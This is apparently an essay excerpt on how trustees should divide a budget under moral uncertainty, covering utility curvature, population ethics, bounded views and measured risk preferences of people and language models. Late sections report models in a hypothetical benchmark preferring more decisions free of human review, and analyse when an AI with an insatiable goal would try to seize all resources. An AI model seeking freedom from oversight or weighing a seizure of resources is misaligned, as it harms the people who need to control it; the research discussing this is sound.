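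Rules that average squared regret using credences can also split the budget. In *Leave No One Undermined* (2025), a planner chooses treatments for groups that respond differently and raises each group's regret to some power before averaging. With a power of 1 the best policy is a corner, and with a power of 2 the planner will often split. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) cites earlier work showing that rules that minimize the worst-case average of squared regret always split, whereas rules based on plain regret often treat everyone or nobody when enough data would reveal which treatment is better.

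AI researchers have tried rules between maximin and the plain sum. In *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021) gave simulated agents one score for performance and another for avoiding harm. One of their functions adds the scores after converting each positive score x to ln(x + 1) and each negative one to 1 − e^(−x), which makes losses count for much more than gains. In a task where agents deliver bottles that break if dropped, agents using this function learned faster than agents using an earlier method based on thresholds.

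### Can a mixture absorb every reason for caution?

Stuart Armstrong argues in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* that nobody needs a separate rule of this kind. Anyone who prefers a minimum rule must expect the weighted sum to cause some problem. They can work out how bad that problem is and how much they would give up to avoid it, then include this in the candidate utilities. An agent that maximizes the weighted sum can then weigh the problem against everything else, which a minimum rule does not allow. If one possibly necessary variable is already below zero, an agent that maximizes the minimum will give up almost any amount of other value for a tiny chance of repairing it. Armstrong describes the argument as "not fully proven".

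Concave utilities work well when the reason for caution is a fact about value. For example, if trustees don't want to leave a cause with nothing because the first few units it receives are vital, they can replace the linear utilities with square roots. Maximizing the weighted sum then gives a 69/31 split.

Fairness between hypotheses is harder to include in the scores. The trustees could add a third hypothesis on which an even split is best, with a score that falls in a straight line to 0 at either corner. If they divide their remaining credence 60/40 between A and B, the allocation with the highest weighted sum is 100/0 until the third hypothesis has a credence of 1/11, or about 9 per cent, and then jumps to 50/50. A different scoring formula could produce something nearer to 60/40. But the trustees would have to believe that an even split has value in itself, and hardly anyone drawn to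 Proportionality believes that. They think splitting the budget is the right way to act on their doubt. Armstrong can answer that fairness is therefore not a good reason to split, but that is what the two sides disagree about.

Distrust of one's own credences doesn't justify a split either, once the mixture includes that distrust. Averaging over the possible errors only gives the trustees another credence, and any credence other than 0.5 leads them to spend the whole budget on one option. Armstrong allows that a minimum may be justified in practice, because people who try to write down all their trade-offs may make clever mistakes, and a cruder rule might be safer. In principle a designer could include those mistakes in the mixture too, but Armstrong doubts that anyone could program a system to correct for its designers' biases about their own biases.

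Manski's planner knows only that the cure rate is between 20 and 90 per cent, and thinks the evidence supports no particular distribution over that range. Armstrong's method can't accommodate this reason for splitting, because asking what to pay to avoid a problem requires a probability for the problem. One can reproduce the planner's split by choosing probabilities that make the two treatments equally good on average, but then every other division is equally good. Trustees who really have credences of 0.6 and 0.4 can't appeal to the planner's reason, though trustees who wrote down 0.6 only because someone asked them for a number perhaps can.

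## Which moral theories are linear in resources

So far the trustees have chosen the shapes of A and B to suit each calculation. A statement such as "only human welfare counts" doesn't determine the shape, but fuller theories of value often do. Many of these theories come from population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes with different numbers of people.

| Theory | What makes an outcome better | How the best achievable value grows with resources |
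|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | A larger sum of welfare | Linearly |
| Critical-level utilitarianism | A larger sum of welfare above a fixed level per life | Linearly, if resources can support lives above that level |
| Prioritarianism | A larger sum, with extra weight on gains to the worse off | Linearly in the number of lives, concavely in what one person gets |
| Average utilitarianism | Higher average welfare | Levels off as people join at a given welfare |
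| Variable-value views | Average welfare times a factor that rises with population up to a limit | Almost linearly at first, then levels off |
| Bounded views | More of some good, up to a ceiling | Levels off |
| Person-affecting views (simple version) | More welfare for people who will exist whatever we do | Concavely, since nobody new can benefit |
| Pluralist and common-sense views | More of several goods | Depends on whether there is a ceiling |
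| Theories of constraints | Nothing that comes in quantities | Has no curve |

The table describes how each theory values outcomes, not money. A theory that is linear in lives saved is still concave in money if a charity takes its cheapest opportunities first. Forethought assumes that such effects disappear at the scale of galaxies, but the trustees cannot assume that for 100 units.

### Fixed populations, several goods and rules

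A simple person-affecting view counts only the welfare of people who will exist whatever the trustees do. Suppose there are N such people, and r units of resources are worth w(r) to each person who receives them. Sharing R units equally then produces a total value of N × w(R/N). If w is concave, so is the total, but it takes N times as many resources to flatten to the same slope as w. With eight billion people, the total is close to linear over a foundation's whole budget. For a civilization that controlled a galaxy, extra resources would add little value, unless lives could keep getting longer or better without limit. Many people who hold such views also think it bad to create miserable lives, and for them the value of preventing future misery can still grow linearly.

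Caring about several things does not by itself put an upper limit on value. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) point out in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that a utilitarian who adds priority for the badly off, or other concerns such as equality, may still have a theory on which value grows without limit. Common-sense morality is harder to classify. Many people feel that Forethought's common-sense utopia, a happy society around one star, would be almost as good as any future could be, which implies a low upper limit on value.

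A theory that consists only of rules, such as "do not kill" and "do not lie", is indifferent between all the divisions of a budget that break no rule. It adds the same number to the expected value of each, so it doesn't affect the choice among them. Trustees with a credence of 0.3 in such a theory, 0.42 in A and 0.28 in B should therefore divide their money as if they had 0.6 in A and 0.4 in B. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, suspects that any plausible theory of this kind needs some substitute for the idea of a good outcome, to explain why a future with a trillion tortured people is worse than one with a billion somewhat unhappy people. A theory with such a substitute does have a utility function over resources, which may be linear or concave. A linear account of goodness doesn't require anyone to maximize it, since it can be combined with a rule against reckless gambles.

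### The argument from separability

A ranking of populations is separable if adding the same unaffected population to two options never changes which is better. Tarsney and Thomas give this definition in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2024). On a separable view, someone choosing between two policies on Earth can ignore the populations of ancient Egypt and distant galaxies.

Suppose the universe is divided into similar regions, so large and far apart that what happens in one has no effect on the others. Let v be the most value that one region's resources can produce. If the value a region contributes does not depend on what the other regions contain, the most that n regions can produce is nv, so the maximum value is linear in resources. A concave view has to reject this independence premise, because on such a view the thousandth region adds less than the first only because 999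 others already exist.

Strictly, the ranking must also be complete, and enough copies of a modest good must be able to outweigh a larger one. Without the second condition, a view that gives absolute priority to the worst off can be separable even though no ordinary sum represents it.

Separability is attractive because denying it has strange results. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a way to greatly improve the lives of the hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty. They find it implausible that this could have only trivial value because many wonderful things happened long ago in remote galaxies.

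People who value equality or variety have a reason to doubt that value is linear in resources. Whether a gain increases inequality depends on how everyone else is doing, and a second copy of a civilization may seem to add less than the first. But these concerns count against linearity only if they apply across the whole universe. Someone who wants equality and variety only within each society can still think that a thousand such societies are a thousand times as good as one.

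### Why a ceiling on the universe may change little

If value has a ceiling, Forethought considers it most natural to apply the ceiling to the universe as a whole. The part that people could ever reach contains about 20 billion galaxies, and Tarsney and Thomas estimate that the whole universe is at least 100 times that size. If it contains many other civilizations, humanity can change its total value by only a small fraction. The value curve is almost straight over such a small change, as it was for Landsburg's small donors, so Forethought concludes that we should treat the view as linear in practice.

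To test this on a small scale, suppose both hypotheses have the same bounded curve and each cause already has some resources that the trustees cannot affect. The next table gives the best division of the trustees' 100 units for two such curves, each with a ceiling of 1.

| Units each cause already has | Best split (A/B) if value is x/(x + 10) | Best split (A/B) if value is 1 − e^(−x/10) |
|---|---|---|
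| 0 | 56/44 | 52/48 |
| 100 | 66/34 | 52/48 |
| 1,000 | 100/0 | 52/48 |

The argument works with x/(x + 10). Once each cause has more than about 435 units from elsewhere, the trustees should act as if value were linear and back A. With the exponential curve, the split never changes, because each further 10 units divide the marginal value by e, or about 2.7, however much the cause already has.

Forethought's conclusion therefore depends on assumptions about both the curve and the size of the universe. It holds if the universe is far below the ceiling or if the curve flattens slowly. If the universe is already close to a ceiling that the curve approaches exponentially, anyone's actions make almost no difference to total value. Two such hypotheses can still be weighed against each other on equal terms, but a linear hypothesis would outweigh either one on any scale that measures the value of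 the universe.

### Average welfare in a large world

Average utilitarianism seems far from linear. In an example from Tarsney and Thomas, ten billion people each have a welfare of 1. One option raises them all to 2, and the other adds people with a welfare of 1.5. However many people the second option adds, the average stays below 1.5, so an average utilitarian prefers the first.

The ranking can reverse if other people or animals exist whatever we do. Say the second option adds a trillion people, and a background population of ten billion has an average welfare of 0. Raising the existing people to 2 now gives an overall average of 1, and adding the trillion gives 1.48. Tarsney and Thomas prove a formula for a background size that guarantees the reversal, about 3.4 billion in this case.

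In general, adding n people with welfare w to a background of Z people with average c changes the average by

n(w − c)/(Z + n).

When n is tiny compared with Z, this is almost exactly proportional to n. Average utilitarianism then gives the same verdicts as critical-level utilitarianism with the critical level at c. Tarsney and Thomas prove similar results for other theories that are not simple sums, each with its own conditions:

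- Variable-value views also approach the critical-level view, but no single threshold for the size of the background covers them all.
- Egalitarian views that subtract a penalty for inequality approach prioritarianism, provided that the whole distribution of welfare in the background stays fixed as it grows and the penalty varies smoothly with that distribution.
- Views that give less weight to people the higher they rank in welfare approach total utilitarianism if the weights never fall below some positive floor, at least for people no worse off than the worst-off in the background.

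If those rank weights shrink geometrically towards zero, the view never becomes linear. In a large enough world, adding one excellent life, slightly worse than the best existing ones, can then do harm that no number of even better lives could outweigh. Tarsney and Thomas call this implication "crazy". They consider only finite populations, although the universe may be infinite.

Whether the real background population is large enough depends on whose welfare counts. Tarsney and Thomas assume that at least 10¹¹ wild mammals have been alive at any time since the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago, and that a tenth of them die each year, which gives about 6.6 × 10¹⁷ past mammals. If the human population stayed at ten billion for another billion years and each person lived a century, there would be 10¹⁷ future people. The next table assumes that future, with a welfare of 2 for each future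 person and 1 for each of the ten billion people alive now. It shows how much average welfare the present people should sacrifice to lower a 50 per cent risk of losing the future by one in a billion.

| Background population, with average welfare 0 | Average utilitarianism | Critical-level utilitarianism, level 0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000000002 | 0.02 |
| 10¹³ | 0.000004 | 0.02 |
| 10²⁰ | 0.02 | 0.02 |

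In the middle row, average utilitarianism gives the future thousands of times more importance than it would in an empty universe. But the sacrifice it justifies for the future depends on the size of the background population, and would hardly increase if the future were ten times as large. The theory becomes linear in future people only when the background population outnumbers them too. If humanity stays on Earth, past animals may be numerous enough. But if it could fill the reachable universe with some 10⁵² lives, the background would have to include a great many alien civilizations, and Tarsney and Thomas are much less confident that those exist.

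An average utilitarian could answer that simple animals should count for less. Counting a mouse as a fiftieth of a person leaves a background of about 10¹⁶, and weighting by lifespan and neurons leaves about 10¹³, the middle row of the table.

Another answer is to average only over people whom our choices could still affect. Tarsney and Thomas reply with an example in which two agents both do this. The earlier agent must create either one person with a welfare of 0, who will die before the later agent acts, or one person at −1, who will live alongside whomever the later agent creates. The later agent can then create three people at 5 or one at 6. If the earlier agent creates the person at 0, the later one averages over the new people alone and creates the single person at 6, for an average of 3 across everyone. If the earlier agent creates the person at −1, the later one creates the three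 people at 5, because they raise the average more, to 3.5. So the earlier agent creates the person at −1, although both agents would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5.

### A ceiling on the difference we make

Someone who believes in a ceiling can avoid the large-world argument by applying the ceiling to the difference people make. The rest of the universe then doesn't affect where we are on the curve.

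A view that is concave in the value one adds can recommend a project that gives the universe as a whole worse prospects. Suppose the rest of the universe is equally likely to contain no units of value or 10. A steady project adds 5 units in either case. A risky project adds 16 if there is nothing elsewhere and nothing if there are already 10. The total is equally likely to be 5 or 15 with the steady project, and 16 or 10 with the risky one, so the risky project gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given total. Yet if the value of adding x units is 1 − e^(−x/5), the steady project has an expected value of 0.63 and the risky one 0.48. The view therefore recommends the steady project, which violates stochastic dominance. Forethought regards this as a major problem.

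It also matters whose difference the ceiling limits. If it limits what humanity as a whole adds, a foundation's 100 units again cover only a small part of the curve, so the trustees should treat the view as close to linear. If it limits what each donor adds, a thousand donors who fund the same cause may each count their gift as a large achievement, while one donor with all their money would count a single achievement near the ceiling.

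### Fussy and easygoing views

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill also sort theories by how much of the possible value a good future is likely to achieve. They call a future "mostly great" if it is at least half as good as the best feasible one, with extinction counted as zero. On an easygoing view, many of the futures humanity might reach without especially aiming at the best would be mostly great, while on a fussy view hardly any would, perhaps fewer than 1 per cent.

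Moorhouse and MacAskill classify linear views as fussy partly because of scale. An ideal society that filled the Milky Way and left the other galaxies empty would achieve one part in 20 billion of what was possible. Their other reason is that, if a few uses of resources are far more efficient than the rest, most ways of using all those galaxies would still waste most of their potential. There is less evidence for this second reason. Forethought mentions a survey in which over half of the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. It also quotes Bertrand Russell's remark that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy, though it suspects hyperbole. These reports concern human brains, and we can learn little from them about how steeply efficiency falls away from the best arrangement of matter.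 Forethought's better argument is that anyone who gives some credence to a very uneven distribution of efficiency should expect an uneven one on average.

Bounded views look more promising for an easygoing outlook, but much depends on how they combine good and bad. Suppose that n star systems' worth of flourishing has value n/(n + 1), so that a utopia around one star has half the maximum possible value, and that n star systems' worth of suffering has value −n/(n + 1). Now imagine a civilization around all 10²² reachable stars that devotes one part in 10²² of its resources to bad things. (The same fraction of the world's $400 trillion of wealth would be about four millionths of a cent.) If we score good and bad separately and add the results, the good is worth almost 1 and the bad −0.5, so the total is only 0.5. With ten times as much bad, the total falls to 0.09.

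On this kind of view, preventing suffering has increasing returns. Going from ten star systems' worth of suffering to nine gains 0.009, while removing the last one gains 0.5. An agent with such a hypothesis should often either spend enough to remove the suffering completely or spend nothing on it.

The result assumes that there is a limit to how bad suffering can make a world, and that one star system's worth of suffering reaches half of that limit. Forethought itself finds any meaningful limit implausible, because in a world near the limit, a small amount of good could justify vast extra suffering. Without a limit, the view is even more sensitive to bad outcomes.

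A view that subtracts the bad from the good before applying the curve would be easygoing, because one part in 10²² hardly changes the balance. But it has an odd implication when a million galaxies of suffering exactly cancel a larger amount of flourishing. The future is then only as good as extinction, yet adding one utopia around a single star makes it mostly great. If such a view has no lower limit on value, it can also favour extinction, because a small chance of a terrible future outweighs a large chance of a wonderful one. Forethought concludes that easygoing views are unlikely to be right.

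The case of one part in 10²² could support a different conclusion. People who think a utopia around one star would be nearly ideal probably do not think that a trace of suffering would ruin a universe of such utopias. If so, the example is as much a reason to reject separate scoring as to think that good futures are rare. Defenders of an easygoing view would then have to explain the tipping point, but would not have to accept that their view is fussy.

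### What each shape costs

Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of risky choices has at least one of three uncomfortable features. In their example, you are dying and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for 10 years that works with probability 0.999, and then keeps offering swaps that each multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 swaps you hold a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

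A *reckless* person will give up any sure thing for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough prize. A *timid* person will, at some point, refuse a slightly lower probability of winning, however much larger the prize becomes. Anyone who is neither must have intransitive preferences, because they would accept every swap in a series leading from the sure thing to the long shot, yet not prefer the long shot to the sure thing.

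People who maximize expected value are reckless exactly when the value they assign to outcomes has no upper limit, and timid exactly when it has one. Diminishing returns alone do not prevent recklessness, as the next table shows.

| Value of x years | Years that make a 1% chance better than 1 year for certain | Swaps accepted from the devil |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: x | More than 100 | All |
| Square root: √x | More than 10,000 | All |
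| Logarithmic: ln(1 + x) | More than about 10³⁰ | About 1,000 |
| Bounded: x/(x + 1) | No number is enough | 3 |

Someone with the logarithmic curve stops at a 37 per cent chance of an unimaginably long life, and would continue if the devil offered a large enough increase. Someone with the bounded curve stops at a 99.7 per cent chance of living 1,000 years. Less sensibly, if the same person were guaranteed 2,000 years, they would refuse any longer life, even one of 10^50,000 years, if it came with an extra 0.1 per cent risk of immediate death.

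Bounded views can also demand extreme caution at ordinary odds. In an example from Beckstead and Thomas, one coin toss gives either 10¹⁰ happy years or an hour of misery, and another gives either 10⁸⁰ happy years or an hour and one second of misery. If 10¹⁰ happy years are already close enough to the ceiling, the first toss is better, because the extra second of misery outweighs the additional happy years. Bounded views can still favor long shots. If a society's past seems to have been excellent, total value may be so near the ceiling that helping everyone now hardly counts. It could then be better to choose an option that helps only a few people, and only if an improbable conspiracy theory about a horrible past is true, because that is the one case where the benefit would make much difference.

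The St Petersburg gamble is the clearest example of the problem with having no ceiling on value. It pays 2 units of value with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. The gamble is therefore better than any prize it can pay, so whatever you win, you should want to exchange it for a new ticket. Reckless people also tend to prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who are nearly certain that infinite value is impossible but still spend almost all their resources researching it instead of building a utopia.

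Ignoring very small probabilities only moves the problem to the threshold. If the cut-off is one in a million, a chance just below it of saving a billion lives counts for less than a chance just above it of saving one life.

By Harsanyi's theorem, trustees who are unsure whether value is linear or bounded in resources have a utility function that is a weighted sum of the two. If the linear function has a positive weight, the sum usually has no ceiling, so the uncertainty does not lead to a middle position. For example, someone with a credence of 0.999 in the bounded curve x/(x + 1) and 0.001 in the linear curve x would prefer a one-in-a-million chance of a prize to 1 unit for certain if the prize exceeded about 500 million units. The threshold is 1 million for someone sure of the linear curve. A different common scale changes the 500 million, but the effect remains as long as the linear hypothesis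 has a positive weight. Beckstead and Thomas see this as a challenge to using expected utility to handle uncertainty about values. People can avoid the effect by following only their favourite theory, as some philosophers propose, or by being certain that value has a ceiling.

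## How human and AI preferences change with quantity

A moral theory often states how value grows with resources. For people and AI systems, researchers have to infer the curve from survey answers or choices, and the way they ask can change the curve they find.

### Income and wellbeing

Economists know most about income. *The marginal utility of income* (Layard, Mayraz and Nickell, 2008) uses six surveys in which people rated their own happiness to estimate the curvature g, which measures how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. Four surveys compared different people at one time, and two followed the same people over several years. Together they covered more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005. The six estimates, one from each survey, lay between 1.19 and 1.34, with a combined value of 1.26.

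At a g of 1.26, doubling someone's income divides the value of their next dollar by about 2.4, and a tenfold rise divides it by 18. With logarithmic utility, where g is 1, the figures are 2 and 10. The logarithm also fits many wellbeing surveys well. Using a g of 1.26 instead of 1 for both hypotheses would change the trustees' split only slightly, from 60/40 to 58/42.

Newer work suggests that the relationship between income and happiness varies between people. *Daniel Kahneman's Underappreciated Last Published Paper* (Capra and Kniesner, 2025) discusses Kahneman's finding, with two co-authors, that happiness rises steadily with the logarithm of income for most people but levels off at about $100,000 a year among the least happy fifth.

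Richard Easterlin observed in 1974 that richer people are happier than poorer people at any one time, yet a country's average happiness need not rise as it grows richer. Oparina, Clark and Layard tested this in *The Easterlin Paradox at 50*, using Gallup polls from over 150 countries between 2009 and 2019. In low-income countries, income raised happiness both across people and over time. In middle-income countries, the results were mixed. If people value money partly because it ranks them above their neighbours, raising everyone's income is worth less than the curve for an individual's income implies.

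Estimates of the marginal utility of income from happiness ratings all depend on assumptions about the survey scale, such as that a step from 6 to 7 means as much as a step from 7 to 8. In *Judging social priority and the marginal utility of income among individuals*, Hammitt notes that every method of estimating marginal utility requires strong assumptions, which its users do not always recognize.

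### Useful money and final value

The income curve describes what happens when one person gets more money, not when more people get the same amount. If the trustees double the incomes of 100 people who earn $5,000, doubling the incomes of another 100 such people does just as much good. At a g of 1.26, a dollar is worth 18 times as much to someone earning $5,000 as to someone earning $50,000. The trustees can therefore use the curve to decide whom to help if A is true, but it makes A concave only once they run out of people as poor as the first ones.

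Money is also a means to other things, and Forethought expects people to turn to what they value for its own sake once they have as much wealth and health as they can use. Evidence from people with incomes between $1,000 and $1 million cannot show whether there is something a person would keep buying with a trillion dollars.

Surveys about distant causes come closer to measuring final value, because the respondents get nothing for themselves. In a study from the early 1990s, the economist William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay for nets to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds a year from drowning in oil ponds. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

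Taken literally, these answers imply that saving 2,000 birds has 91 per cent of the value of saving 200,000. If the trustees' whole budget could save 200,000 birds, and B's utility followed this pattern, a single unit of the budget would nearly satisfy B.

Other explanations of the answers seem more likely. Kahneman suggested that people picture one bird soaked in oil and base their payment on that picture, which is the same in all three versions. A household that puts aside about $80 for wildlife, whatever the money achieves, would also give these answers. Nobody in the study compared the three numbers, and probably few people who did would call the largest rescue only a tenth better than the smallest. Other surveys of this kind have found that payments rise with quantity, though usually much less than proportionally. The bird study is good evidence that people ignore quantity when they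 have nothing to compare it with, but poor evidence that they think the last 198,000 birds hardly matter.

### What very rich people would buy

Forethought expects linear preferences to determine most spending once advanced AI has made people extremely rich. How soon that happens depends on how sharply their other wants level off. Suppose each dollar spent on a linear good is worth 0.1, and the person has one other want. If spending x dollars on that want is worth ln x, it gets only the first $10, and the rest goes to the linear good. With √x, it gets the first $25. With x^0.9, which is only slightly curved, it gets the first $3.5 billion. The income estimates support the forecast, since a g of 1.26 means that value levels off faster than the logarithm.

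Forethought also argues that people with diminishing returns are less willing to take large risks for large rewards, so they may trade most of their resources to people with linear values. Suppose two people each own 10 units near Earth and a claim to a distant region. Each claim is equally likely to be worth 1,000 units or nothing, because somebody else may have settled there already. One person values resources linearly and the other logarithmically. The logarithmic person would swap half of their distant claim for the linear person's 10 nearby units. Both are better off by their own values, but the linear person now expects to own 750 units and the other 270.

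This works for a single gamble, but over a long series the linear agents may ruin themselves. Suppose 1,000 linear agents and 1,000 agents who follow Kelly's rule start with one unit each. Each agent bets on a separate series of the two-horse races described earlier, where the favourite wins 60 per cent of the time and pays double. The linear agents stake everything on the favourite each time. After 10 races about six of them have any money left, but together they own around 6,000 units, against some 1,500 for all the Kelly bettors. After 20 races there is a 96 per cent chance that no linear agent owns anything. Linear values would therefore come to dominate if the future depends on a few big gambles that different people take separately, but would tend to die out if everyone must bet everything many times.

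Present behaviour also gives some reason to doubt the forecast. Forethought observes, without citing a dataset, that people who learn that some charities do far more good per dollar than others very rarely give away a much larger part of their income. They seem to spend a fixed fraction on shared moral goals whatever the price, as someone with logarithmic values would. If this holds for very rich people too, neither making a cause cheaper nor having billions of people agree to match each other's contributions will raise spending on it.

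Forethought sketches how this could arise from bargaining inside one person, between a part that cares about private goods and a part that cares about shared ones, with equal weight. If both parts have the same kind of utility function, the Nash rule gives each a constant share of the budget. If the private part instead values x units at ln(1 + x) and the shared part is linear, private goods get about 34 per cent of a budget of 10 units and 16 per cent of a budget of 1,000. The linear part's share grows as the person gets richer, but private spending keeps growing too. If the person instead maximized the sum of the two utilities, private spending would stop at a fixed amount.

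We cannot tell from people's behaviour today whether the very rich will act on linear or concave preferences, because a linear preference with a small weight would not noticeably affect choices at an ordinary income.

### Curves in language models

Researchers can easily fit a curve to a language model's answers because they can ask it the same question thousands of times, but the curve may still be hard to interpret. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, and to answer with a single letter. They asked each question with the options in both orders, then calculated the utilities that best predicted the choices. The more consistently a model preferred one outcome to another, the larger the gap between their utilities.

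To study quantities, they used outcomes of the form "N units of X", where X might be lives in a particular country or a certain person's wellbeing. They fitted the curve

U(N) = a × ln N + b,

with separate values of a and b for each good. The curve often fitted very well, and GPT-4o's utilities for different amounts of wellbeing followed it closely. However, Mazeika and colleagues dropped any good for which the error exceeded a threshold, so the good fit partly reflects which goods they kept.

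The gaps between fitted utilities come from how consistently a model chooses. A model that prefers 20 lives to 10 exactly as reliably as it prefers 2,000 to 1,000 will therefore tend to produce a logarithmic curve, even if it would treat every life as equally valuable in a gamble. Under a truly logarithmic utility, saving 11 people for certain is better than a coin flip between saving one and saving 100. Mazeika and colleagues compared the utilities of lotteries with the average utilities of their results, and the difference shrank as models became more capable. But that test used general outcomes and did not check the curves fitted to numbers of lives.

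In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) found that models' ratings depend heavily on how they are asked. They asked models to rate how gains and losses of £0.20 to £12 would feel, on a scale from −50 to 50, and fitted a power function of the amount to the ratings. An exponent of 1 means the ratings are proportional to the money. When nine models rated each amount in a separate conversation, the exponents were between 0.01 and 0.37, far below the usual human estimate of 0.88. Even tiny sums often got nearly the highest rating. When two of the models rated many amounts in one prompt, the exponents rose to between 0.87 and 0.98.

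For GPT-5 nano, the exponent rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.98. Trustees who used the first curve for both hypotheses would split their budget about 62 to 38, while those who used the second would give everything to A. Like the people in the bird study, the models ignored quantity mainly when they had nothing to compare it with. In choices between a gamble and a sure sum, which force a comparison, five of the nine models took the gamble at least 94 per cent of the time when it had the higher expected value and at most 10 per cent of the time when it had the lower. The models' own ratings did not reliably predict those choices better than the amounts of money did.

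### Risk attitudes

Choices between gambles are the evidence that matters for the trustees, because the scale in Harsanyi's theorem depends on how a hypothesis ranks lotteries. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had models choose between a coin flip for 20 tokens or nothing and a sure number of tokens. The sure amount equivalent to the gamble was 7.6 tokens for GPT-4.1, 9.3 for GPT-5.1 and 9.5 for GPT-5.6. The last figure is as close to the risk-neutral value of 10 as the method could measure, since it used only whole-number offers.

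Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models come closer to risk neutrality because they calculate the expected value and follow it. Older models also moved closer when the prompt listed all the sure amounts at once or asked for reasoning before the answer, both of which make the calculation easier.

When the gambles were in dollars, the models' answers depended on the stakes. Each gamble now paid either half or one and a half times its expected value, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. The table shows the fraction of the expected value that each model would give up to avoid the gamble. Next to each fraction is the trustees' best split if utility under both hypotheses had the constant curvature that implies that fraction.

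| Model | Given up at $10 | Matching split, A/B | Given up at $10 million | Matching split, A/B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 100/0 | 8% | 66/34 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 75/25 | 15% | 59/41 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 63/37 | 24% | 55/45 |

Two smaller models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4 per cent of risk-neutral at every level. People also become more cautious as stakes rise, so the larger models may be reproducing a pattern in their training data. No single power utility function describes the larger models' preferences, and a test with small sums understates their caution with large ones.

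The recipient also mattered. Claude Opus 5 treated the coin flip for 20 tokens as worth 9.1 guaranteed tokens when choosing for itself, 9.5 for another AI and 8.0 for a person. Five of the nine models distinguished between recipients, and all five were at least as cautious for a person as for themselves or another AI.

One scenario offered models more freedom from human review. Claude Opus 5 chose a guarantee of 14 unreviewed decisions in every 100 over a coin flip between 80 and 10, explaining that it did not value independent decisions for their own sake. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol turned down a guarantee of 34 because the coin flip averaged 45. They treated autonomy as something to maximize, with the hundredth unreviewed decision worth as much as the first. The questions were hypothetical, and Mikaelson and colleagues warn that the answers may not predict what models do as agents.

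Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments described by their average return and variability. In contrast to the general result of the token experiments, all twelve were averse to risk, by amounts that varied between AI companies. Moving an option to another place in the list, or adding a third option that was plainly worse, could change how strongly a model preferred one investment. The disagreement with the token experiments is smaller than it looks, because a simple expected-value calculation doesn't settle a choice between investments that differ in variability, and everyday financial advice recommends caution.

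### Keeping a target and pushing past it

A model may describe balanced preferences and still fail to act on them over many steps. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two older models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in simple text games of 100 steps, with ten trials of each game per model. In one game the model had to keep a number near a target despite random changes, and both models mostly managed this. With two such numbers to control, they sometimes kept one near its target but drove the other far above its own. In one trial GPT-4o mini kept increasing the amount it added to the second number, by 5 at a time, and ended almost 11,000 above the target of 100.

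Another game is close to the trustees' problem. At each step, the model divided up to 10 units between two totals, which started at 110 and 120. The reward for each total grew with its logarithm, and a penalty grew with the gap between them. The best policy was to make the totals equal and then split the units equally. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku began with sensible mixtures, but from the eleventh step on it put all 10 units into the first total, which reached 1,076 while the second stayed at 154. By then, adding a unit to the second total would have increased the logarithmic reward seven times as much as adding it to the first. The last step added less than one point of logarithmic reward and brought a penalty of 460 points, and the model could see both figures after every step. Adding a hint about balance to the instructions improved performance but did not prevent such failures.

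Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several causes for these failures, including that training on a plain sum of rewards favours corner solutions and that models copy the pattern of their own earlier answers. Some of the records fit the second explanation closely. In one trial GPT-4o mini divided the units 5 and 5, then 4 and 6, then 3 and 7, and so on down to 0 and 10, where it stayed. That looks more like continuing a number series than like valuing the second total without limit. The study reports selected trials and no average scores, so it shows that such failures happen but not how often. It is also weak evidence about current models.

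### Would an AI's goals be satiable?

Shulman's proposal to build systems whose demands take few resources to satisfy assumes that developers can make all of a system's goals satiable. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt this in *Can the AI be satisfied*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A person's need for oxygen is easy to satisfy, but someone who also wants to improve the world is insatiable overall. Similarly, if even one of an AI's many complicated goals is insatiable, the AI has a use for all the resources it can reach. If each of 20 goals had an independent 5 per cent chance of being insatiable, the chance of at least one would be 64 per cent.

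They add that even a simple goal could use unlimited resources. An AI whose only aim was to paint a particular car red could always use a little more to check that the car was red, or to guard it against anyone who might repaint it.

The argument shows that such an AI would have some use for more resources, but whether it would fight for them also depends on its chance of winning. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that an AI can either take 1 unit for certain or try to seize all 100. One unit fully satisfies most of its goals, which are together worth 1. Its remaining goal is linear and worth L if it gets all 100 units.

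| Chance that seizure succeeds | The AI accepts the offer if L is below |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.02 |
| 90% | 0.11 |
| 99% | 0.01 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 |

At even odds of winning, the insatiable goal has to matter as much as all the others together before the AI prefers to fight, but at 99.9 per cent it needs to matter only a thousandth as much. This probably explains much of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Soares, who have in mind a superintelligence that is almost sure to win, and Shulman, who was writing about systems that could plausibly, but not confidently, threaten humanity. Satiable goals offer real protection against the systems Shulman had in mind, but very little against a superintelligence that is almost sure to win. The same logic applies to the red car, since extra certainty is worth so little to an AI that is already 99.9 per cent sure that a modest risk of losing everything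 would outweigh it.

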